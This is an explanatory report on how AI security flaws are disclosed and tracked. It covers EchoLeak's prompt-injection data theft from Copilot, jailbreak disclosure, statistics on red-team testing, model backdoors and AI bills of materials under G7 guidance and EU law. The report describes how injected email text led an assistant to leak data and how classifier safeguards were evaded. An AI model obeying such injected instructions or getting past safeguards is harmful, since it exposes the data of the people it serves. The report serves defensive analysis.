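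Searching by type of flaw doesn't solve the problem, because EchoLeak is listed in its record under a general injection category that long predates language models. That category comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of flaw types. The catalogue has a newer entry for language-model prompts, but according to that entry's guidance, indirect prompt injection may belong under a different one.

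Willison's description of the pattern is more useful than the record for this purpose. An assistant is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can supply, and can send data out. An organisation can check every assistant it uses for these three conditions without knowing which model is inside, and reliably establishing that any one of them is absent rules the theft out. The third condition is the hardest to check, as Microsoft had tried to block the ways data could leave and had missed one of its own services.

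### How the CVE Program treats AI services

The rules have no separate definition of a vulnerability for AI. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems, or conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. EchoLeak easily meets that definition because an outsider could read confidential files. The rules mention AI only once, in a list of technologies, including cloud services, that must not be the sole basis for deciding whether a flaw gets a number.

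EchoLeak's record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which is required when a flaw affects only products that exist as hosted services. This requirement appears to have applied when Microsoft published the record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) had taken effect four weeks earlier, and the 2026 revision history lists no change to the requirement since that version.

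A hosted service usually has no version number that customers can see, and EchoLeak's record lists the affected version as "-". The record's machine-readable product name matches every version of Copilot, with no end point, so a scanner that applied this name literally would report today's Copilot as vulnerable. The rules allow a record to identify affected products by date, which would be far more informative for a hosted service. If Microsoft had given the day in May when it completed the fix, customers would have known which period of mail and activity to review.

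Whether a flaw in a hosted service gets a record depends heavily on the provider. Microsoft began publishing records for cloud flaws that require no action from customers in June 2024, and Google followed later that year, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2024), which governs the catalogue. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". A flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT, which OpenAI could fix on its own servers, would probably have no record unless somebody else arranged one. A customer who compared Microsoft's and OpenAI's assistants by counting records would therefore mostly be measuring the companies' publication policies.

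OpenAI's policy seems hard to reconcile with the rule about cloud services, but it can reasonably be defended. Under the rules, a flaw should get a CVE number if it could cause significant harm or if someone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk. The second condition arguably doesn't apply when a provider has fixed everything itself. This defence is weaker for a flaw that exposed customers' data for months, because the customers may have legal duties to assess what they lost. If someone finds and publishes a flaw that the supplier declines to number, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another organisation assign the number within 72 hours.

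### Jailbreaks and other model behaviour

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards. The user who types it usually wants the forbidden answer, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, false statements by its models and other problems of behaviour or content from its CVE policy, and directs people to report them through separate channels.

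The 2026 rules support the same conclusion, though less explicitly. Under them, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw, so a new phrasing that evades a classifier probably doesn't qualify by itself. Aim Labs' evasion of Microsoft's classifier might not have qualified, but the link filter had a specific gap, and the attack as a whole let outsiders take data.

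In October 2025 a working group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft playbook clarifying when AI flaws, including prompt injection and model files that run code, should get CVE numbers. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number is useful if it identifies a particular flaw that someone can fix. Any model can produce bad output if an attacker has unrestricted access to it, so giving each model its own number would only repeat that models have this weakness. NVIDIA compares the model to a database behind a badly written website. If the website passes an attacker's commands to the database, the website is what needs fixing. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because the backdoor is in a specific file.

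This argument fits EchoLeak well, because Microsoft could change Copilot's filters and permissions without waiting for a model that never obeys injected text. NVIDIA publishes models itself and has an interest in keeping its weights out of the catalogue, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest. However, suppose a published prompt reliably makes one model obey text in retrieved documents, and 500 companies have built assistants on that model. NVIDIA's approach would require up to 500 separate records, and the companies would receive no common notice to check their assistants.

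### Proposals for separate reports

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed the broader term "flaw" to include what the CVE definition leaves out. It defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, which would cover biased output as well as security problems.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Someone who finds an attack that works on five companies' models normally has to report it to each company separately.

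Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that produces one machine-readable report and can send it to many recipients. Users first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the remaining questions, only six of which are compulsory. The form can also collect details that developers said they need, such as the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name.

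For a flaw like EchoLeak, this system could have shown other developers the technique months before the public learned of it. But no one has yet measured the system's effect on reporting or repair, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or API dependencies to future work. They also acknowledge that a central channel for unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The reports go to developers, coordinators and databases, so a customer would benefit only if a developer found its own assistant vulnerable and announced it.

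Developers don't always agree that there is something to announce. Gleave, who wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, leads a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Even with those contacts, the nonprofit finds that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers without such contacts may also break a developer's usage policy by testing its models, and legal protections for security research may not clearly cover them.

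A common severity scale might reduce some of these disputes. Anthropic notes that no agreed framework exists for jailbreaks, and in June 2026 it proposed one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists its four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. None measures how many models or products the jailbreak works on. Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The scale could help developers and governments discuss a jailbreak, but a customer would still have to work out its own exposure.

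### What 100 clean tests can establish

An organisation that gets no answer from its supplier can try the published attack on its own assistant. If the attack works even once, the assistant is vulnerable. If it never works, the assistant may still be vulnerable, because some attacks succeed only occasionally.

Suppose the attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

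(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials with no successes, the bound is about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, 100 failures in a row would happen only about one time in 20.

At a 3% success rate, an attacker who sends 200 emails has a probability of 1 − 0.97^200, or about 99.8%, of succeeding at least once.

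| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6% |

The true rate may be well below the bound, and the trials can't distinguish a small rate from zero. But an attacker could make more than 200 attempts. At a rate of 0.03%, sending one email to each of 10,000 employees would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if Copilot or a similar assistant retrieved every email.

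The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which can easily be untrue. If the assistant always gives the same reply to the same input, 100 repeats amount to one trial. Shared conditions also reduce the effective number of trials. A team might run ten trials in each of ten test mailboxes, but if success depends mainly on what else is in the mailbox, the result is closer to ten trials than 100. The upper bound for ten clean trials is about 26% (3/n is slightly too high when n is this small).

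It also assumes that the system stays the same, which customers of a hosted model can't count on. Microsoft was changing Copilot's defences between April and May 2025. Anyone who tested the attack throughout that period and pooled the results would have calculated an average across different versions of the system rather than the success rate for any one version.

The attacks in the test must also represent what a real attacker would send, which is probably the weakest assumption. Once an attack is public, a provider may block its exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Hundreds of failed attacks with the published text would then give no evidence about a reworded version. A tester can use many variations, but the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same mixture, and an attacker will keep the variations that work. In June 2026 the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published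 a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. Such a proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it easily.

Finally, the tester has to notice when an attack succeeds. EchoLeak sent the data out while the reply was loading, so a team that only read Copilot's replies could have recorded a successful theft as a failed attack. To detect the theft, the team would have needed its own server to receive the stolen data, or records of network traffic.

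Developers' own figures for how often a safeguard works also describe single attempts, and an attacker can usually make more than one. According to Resilient Cyber, after Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and a US government testing centre confirmed the result. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. The model might still refuse the requests that got through, and Anthropic might suspend the account after the first few blocked attempts.

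### How far an attack carries over to other models

Defenders would save a lot of work if the results of testing one model also applied to others. Longpre and colleagues call attacks that affect many AI systems "universal flaws". They cite 2023 research by Zou and others, who searched for adversarial text using open models and found that it also worked on commercial ones. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the finding supports the possibility that attacks transfer between models but is a poor guide to how often they do now.

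The Fable 5 case provides more recent but indirect evidence. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and demonstrate attacks on them. Anthropic found in tests that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from three companies, could do the same. But Anthropic described the task as borderline and close to routine defensive work, so some of these models may have done it without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The researchers also typed their requests directly, which differs from a model reading a stranger's email. The result doesn't show how often an injection that works on one assistant would work on another.

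EchoLeak's route for sending data out depended on a gap in Microsoft's link filter and on a Teams service, so the exact email would probably have failed against another company's assistant. Hiding instructions in material that the assistant retrieves transfers to other assistants much more easily, as the dozen earlier products show. A rival's assistant could therefore pass every test with the published email and still be vulnerable to one written for it.

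Even if a model follows injected instructions every time, data theft like EchoLeak's would fail if the assistant cannot send data outside the company, although the attacker could still make it give employees false answers. A customer who can confirm that the assistant has no way to send data out has stronger evidence against data theft than 10,000 trials without a successful attack would provide. That evidence still holds if the model changes, as long as nobody adds a new connection.

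## The G7 parts list for AI systems

Customers need an accurate description of an AI system's parts and connections to confirm that an assistant cannot send data outside the company, or to find out which base model a product like Composer 2 uses. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which sets out what such a description should contain. It is the main official proposal for an AI bill of materials, which extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to models, datasets and other AI components.

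The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan wrote the list with the European Commission. Italy and Germany led the work, and experts from the agencies agreed on the details between August 2025 and February 2026. The list is voluntary, and the agencies state that it creates no requirements, standards or legislation. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the list to change as AI develops. A supplier still needs an ordinary SBOM for its code, because AI systems are also software.

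The document groups its 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, with which tool, and the author's signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components, producer, version and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, hash, description, training methods |
| Datasets | 10 | Name, hash, provenance, sensitivity, licence |
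| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to any list of hardware parts |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, uptime and response times |

### The elements an exposure check needs

Because of the models and datasets clusters, a supplier who follows the G7 guidance lists the weights and training data, which it could leave out under CISA's 2026 standard for ordinary SBOMs.

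For each model, the supplier should give at least one identifier, such as a CPE string or a package URL (purl), and all of them if there are several. Listing them all makes a match more likely, because an advisory might use any of them. Hosted models are harder to match because they don't come from a package site with a shared naming scheme. The guidance allows identifiers that a company invented for its own use, but an advisory's author might not know them.

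The agencies define the model hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact", a definition taken from ordinary software. Weights aren't executable, but an accompanying example makes clear that they count and allows the supplier to hash the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts". Two suppliers using the same model could therefore hash different files and publish values that don't match. Whoever compiles the list should mark the hash as unknown if they have no access to the file. Hashes for hosted models will usually be unknown, since the company building a product on such a model never receives the weights.

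The models cluster has no separate element for lineage. Lineage falls under "model description", a general field that also covers the model's capabilities and known weaknesses, so a supplier can meet the guidance with a sentence of ordinary prose. Other elements may contain some structured information about lineage. The metadata cluster has an element for relationships between software components, including "largely derived from", which a careful supplier could use for models. The "model producer" element can hold several names, including the company that did the original training. A list for Composer 2 could therefore name Moonshot AI beside Cursor, but that wouldn't show which Moonshot model Cursor had used.

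The element for known vulnerabilities can be a fixed link to the supplier's security page. A link makes sense because new flaws appear every day, and a copy in the list would soon be out of date. But a scanner can do little with a page written for people. A link to machine-readable VEX statements would be much more useful, and the guidance allows but does not call for one.

The "system data flow" element covers the outside services that a system calls, including web searches. This would help a customer judge whether an assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot can send data out, if the supplier has found every route. But the supplier can give the information as a link or a description, so a person may have to read it. None of the 50 elements is for the system's prompts.

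The agencies tell authors to write "unknown" when a model's version or hash is missing, but give no such instruction for its lineage or the dataset elements. If a description lists no base model, a customer can't tell whether the developer trained the model from scratch, kept the base model secret or forgot to mention it.

### A support assistant as an example

Suppose a retailer buys a support assistant from a small software company. An embedding model converts each shopper's question into numbers, which the assistant uses to find relevant articles in a retrieval index. A software library called `chatroute` then sends the question and the articles to a hosted model, which writes the reply. All the names here are invented. The software company has followed the G7 guidance and recorded the following.

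| Part | Version | Identifier | Hash | What the record gives about its origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borealis, the hosted model | `borealis-2026-08-14` | The provider's own name for it | Unknown | Producer's name only |
| `fjord-embed`, the embedding model | A commit on Hugging Face | A purl with that commit | Recorded | "Fine-tuned from fjord-7b", in the description |
| Retrieval index | Built on 2 November | The vendor's internal name | Recorded, but changes with each rebuild | The retailer's help articles |
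| `chatroute`, the library | 4.1.2 | `pkg:pypi/chatroute@4.1.2` | Recorded | Its developer's name |

Two notices then appear on the same day. One is an advisory that versions 4.0.0 to 4.1.3 of `chatroute` let anyone who can upload an attachment read files on the server. In the other, researchers report a backdoor in the weights of `fjord-7b`, an open-weight language model. They publish the hash of the weights file but haven't yet worked out what triggers the backdoor.

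| Question | Answer | How the retailer gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the assistant contain an affected version of `chatroute`? | Yes | Automatically, from the purl and version |
| Can a shopper upload an attachment? | No, the vendor has switched this off | From the vendor |
| Does the assistant contain the published `fjord-7b` file? | No recorded hash matches | Automatically, but Borealis has no hash to compare |
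| Does `fjord-embed` descend from `fjord-7b`? | Yes | Somebody reads the description |
| Did the backdoor survive the fine-tuning? | Unknown | From the vendor's tests, once the trigger is public |
| Does Borealis descend from `fjord-7b`? | Unknown | Only from the company that runs Borealis |

The retailer's scanner handles the library advisory well, but it doesn't need the AI elements, because an ordinary SBOM would include the purl and version. The vendor could also publish its answer about attachments as a VEX statement so that customers wouldn't have to ask.

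The hash comparison is the step most likely to mislead the retailer. A simple scanner would compare the published hash with those in the record, find no match and show a clean result for the whole assistant. A better one would report that it couldn't check Borealis and that the lack of a match for `fjord-embed` doesn't rule out a backdoor inherited from another file.

The vendor could have made the fourth answer automatic by recording the purl of `fjord-7b` in a "derived from" relationship. The record would also need the exact version, in case only one release contained the backdoor. The vendor did not make `fjord-embed`, so it would probably copy the model's lineage from Hugging Face, where only about 30% of models have a base model listed.

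A backdoor in an embedding model could make any article containing a certain phrase appear relevant to every question. If the vendor replaced `fjord-embed` as a precaution, it would also have to rebuild the retrieval index. The G7 guidance has no specific place to record that the index depends on that model, although the vendor could mention it in the description of data flows.

For Borealis, the retailer has no contract with the provider, so it has to ask the vendor to ask the provider. Customers waited on similar chains of suppliers for news about Log4j. The provider may also know the answer and refuse to give it.

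### A smaller core and a duty to answer

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, criticise the G7 list and propose an alternative. They work for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs. They support AI bills of materials, but argue that the G7 document doesn't establish a baseline because the agencies call its elements "not mandatory". (They count 48 fields, though the seven clusters contain 50.)

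That objection is weak, because CISA's 2026 standard for ordinary SBOMs isn't binding either, and a customer can still insist on everything in it. Friedman and Leiserson's complaint about vague fields is stronger. They think some fields would need considerable standardisation work before suppliers could fill them in consistently. The examples under "security controls", for instance, range from encryption and physical protection to administrative measures and defences against prompt injection. One supplier could write a single word and another could link to a long security manual, and no program could compare the two.

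They also object that government experts wrote the list without a broad public process. The original US guidance on SBOMs came from open meetings of software companies, open-source developers and security researchers, which in their view gave toolmakers a common target. Friedman helped run those meetings, so it is unsurprising that he prefers that approach, but the G7 list does rely on companies choosing to use it, and they had little part in writing it.

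Friedman and Leiserson's proposed core has nine fields for each model and nine for each dataset, on top of a full SBOM. The equivalent G7 clusters have 23 elements, so most of the reduction comes from leaving out the 17 elements on the wider system, infrastructure, security and performance. The core has separate fields for the model's lineage, its supplier and the organisation that created it. For Composer 2, the base model's supplier would be Fireworks AI and its creator Moonshot AI, so a customer could check for a break-in at either company.

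The smaller core includes a dataset's name, supplier and creator, but leaves its lineage and original sources for later work because they are hard to describe consistently. A team tracing the images in LAION-5B would need the lineage and sources. The smaller core also omits data flows, the G7 element most relevant to an attack like EchoLeak.

Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record missing information as a "known unknown". In the example, the vendor would write that the lineage of Borealis is unavailable. CISA's standard for ordinary SBOMs already distinguishes unknown information from withheld information, and an AI list could do the same. A scanner could then report "cannot tell" instead of "no match". Before buying the assistant, the retailer could also see that it would not be able to trace a warning about the hosted model's ancestors.

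Agreement on a list will take time, so they suggest that governments and other customers impose a simpler duty now. Suppliers would have to know what is in their products, track what they don't know and answer questions about new risks. The sample contract language requires an inventory "sufficient to enable a timely assessment" of newly discovered vulnerabilities and concerns about models or data. The inventory would cover models, retrieval resources, tools and outside services. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the outside components in their custom software, but doesn't prescribe a format.

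With such a clause, the retailer could require the vendor to investigate the `fjord-7b` warning. But "timely" could mean a day or a month unless the contract defines it. The clause also wouldn't bind the company that runs Borealis unless the vendor had a similar contract with it. A customer who can't see the inventory has to trust the supplier that it exists and is accurate. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this and suggest outside certification and legal penalties for false claims. They regard the duty as a step towards giving customers the list itself, so they don't have to question every vendor whenever a threat appears.

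Their sample legislation gives officials 540 days to write the minimum elements and another 180 to put them into contracts. Most AI products will change their models during those roughly two years, perhaps several times. Partly for this reason, they advise lawmakers not to fix the individual fields in law. They also caution that even a good list can't show what a system is doing at a given moment, especially if the system contains agents that choose tools and fetch data while they run.

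### What suppliers gain from secrecy

Disclosure lets customers respond faster to a new threat, and it may lead suppliers to choose better parts. A company that carefully checks where its models and data came from has higher costs than one that doesn't. If customers can't see the difference, they have little reason to pay for it. Friedman and Leiserson argue that more equal information between suppliers and customers would reward the careful company.

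Suppliers have understandable reasons to resist disclosing these details. Many of the largest model developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. A competitor who learned which data a developer used, and how it filtered and combined them, could avoid some expensive experiments. A detailed list could also help copyright holders sue and help attackers identify products that contain a newly discovered flaw.

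These reasons are stronger for some fields than for others. Naming an open-weight base model tells a competitor little, because anyone can download it, but a complete account of the training data would reveal far more. Cursor may have preferred not to advertise that Composer 2 started from another company's work, but naming Kimi K2.5 would not have revealed Cursor's own additional training, which was harder to copy.

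Limited disclosure can also meet some of the objections. A supplier can show its list only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, which makes the list less useful to attackers and competitors. It can also answer a narrow question without handing over the list. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid AI systems built on data collected outside any data protection regime. The supplier could provide a certificate or an outside assessment instead of describing all its data.

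A developer could truthfully deny using LAION-5B and still have trained on some of the same images, so asking only about the dataset doesn't establish whether those images were used. A supplier with poor records could also give a wrong answer without either side noticing.

### What current tools record

Suppliers who want to produce an AI bill of materials can already choose between two established formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can hold details of a model's training, data and ethical considerations. With either format, someone still has to find the information to enter.

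Pepe and colleagues built AIGen to collect this information from the systems that developers use. Much of it comes from MLflow, a program that records the settings and results of training runs. AIGen also searches code and documentation, and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. The researchers added MLflow to eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields AIGen produced. They judged 59% perfect and 32% good, with minor omissions.

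The remaining 9% or so had substantial gaps or factual errors. Fields copied from structured records, such as training settings, were consistently perfect. The language model was less reliable and sometimes invented details or lost track of a long file. It had only 8 billion parameters, and a current model would probably do better. Still, lineage often appears in descriptive text, and an invented base model could lead a customer to wrongly rule out a threat. AIGen handles licences more safely. If it can't establish one, it enters SPDX's standard "no assertion" value, which is close to the known unknowns that Friedman and Leiserson want.

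*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, a platform that gets its information by running the training itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and a few settings. The platform trains the model in a locked-down environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a CycloneDX list linked to a record of the process. Anyone with the platform's public key can check that nobody has altered the list, and can compare a file with the hash in the record.

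If the developer of `fjord-embed` had used such a platform, the record would include the hash of the `fjord-7b` file used in training. The retailer's scanner could then have matched that hash to the researchers' warning automatically. But the platform records one training step at a time. If `fjord-7b` came from an older model, somebody would have to find and connect that model's record too. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatic linking of records to future work.

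Producing the list took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The tests ran on a single ordinary computer. Hashing the files of a very large model would take longer, though probably still a tiny part of the training time. The platform's limited flexibility is a bigger obstacle. It is a proof of concept that supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, one of several training frameworks, and developers can't run their own code on it. If they could, a dishonest developer could falsify the record. The platform also doesn't detect poisoned data in a valid format, a limitation it shares with other signed training records.

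*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for the model's hash, its training data and the conditions in which it runs. The accompanying software also looks up each dependency in two vulnerability databases. In a simulated research environment with a model for predicting cancer outcomes, 96.2% of the software's vulnerability matches were correct, but this figure doesn't count the flaws it missed. The look-ups use purls and CPE strings for software, so the result also doesn't show that anyone can match warnings about model weights as accurately.

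The largest test of generated lists, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 public Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each list's completeness out of 100. The average was 54.31, and none scored above 68.7.

| Information | Share of lists that contain it |
| --- | --- |
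| Name, version and purl | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Dataset | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The purls help with exposure checks, because a warning that names the exact model can be matched to them. The result for datasets is also much better than the 7.1% an earlier study found across all Hugging Face models, probably in part because people document popular models more carefully.

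The lowest figures are less reliable. The generator found intended uses for none of the almost 98,000 models, but many Hugging Face pages have a heading for them, so it probably failed to extract the information. Almost every list had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder, perhaps for the same reason. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear. Their figures are a better guide to what a customer would get from this tool than to what developers have written.

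The score is also a poor measure of readiness for an exposure check. Every list earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as the name of the format and a serial number. The researchers report on the presence of fields such as a model's vocabulary size and energy use, but not its base model or a hash of its weights. A list could therefore score well without helping with the warning about `fjord-7b`. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were compressed or redistributed copies of well-known models, and lineage matters most for such copies.

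### What EU law requires, and who may see it

Two European laws will make suppliers document much of this information, though neither requires an AI bill of materials. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, and the AI Act sets rules for AI systems and models based on their risks and capabilities. The dates below come from Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose October 2026 update includes the delays lawmakers agreed this year.

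| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Most of the law, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents, starting within 24 hours |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk systems in uses that the law lists |
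| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties, including the SBOM |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate |

As of December 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report attacks but not yet to produce an SBOM. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a severe incident could include an attacker putting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates. Attackers did much the same with LiteLLM's releases in March and October. Manufacturers should also tell their users about such incidents.

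When the SBOM duty begins, it will be narrower than current guidance. The law, quoted in *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, requires a machine-readable list that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". Like the 2021 US guidance, this minimum lets a manufacturer leave out transitive dependencies. The European Commission can specify the SBOM's format and elements. It helped write the G7 guidance and could make some of that guidance's AI elements compulsory, but it is not obliged to.

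Customers have no general right to see the SBOM. Under the rule on user instructions, reproduced on the legal site SpringLex (2024), a manufacturer has to explain where to find the SBOM only if it has decided to share it. The SBOM is part of the technical documentation, which the manufacturer must keep available for at least ten years to market surveillance authorities, who can obtain it by making a reasoned request. Authorities may also collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to study Europe's dependence on particular software, but they may give only anonymised totals to the EU group running the study. These rules could help a regulator investigate a manufacturer, but the retailer couldn't use them to find out whether its assistant contained `chatroute`.

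The AI Act goes further into models and data. Friedman and Leiserson note that it requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including their design, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. That would cover several of the G7 elements, but again the documents are for the authorities. A shop's support assistant also probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

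The rules for general-purpose models are more useful to the retailer's vendor. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of such a model to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on it, and to publish a summary of its training content. If Borealis falls under these rules, the vendor can ask its developer for that documentation. If the public summary names individual datasets, it could also show whether the developer used a well-known one such as LAION-5B. Neither requirement obliges the developer to answer a question about a particular backdoor by a particular date. To get such an answer, the retailer would need a clause in its contract with the vendor, and the vendor would need one in its contract with the company that runs Borealis.
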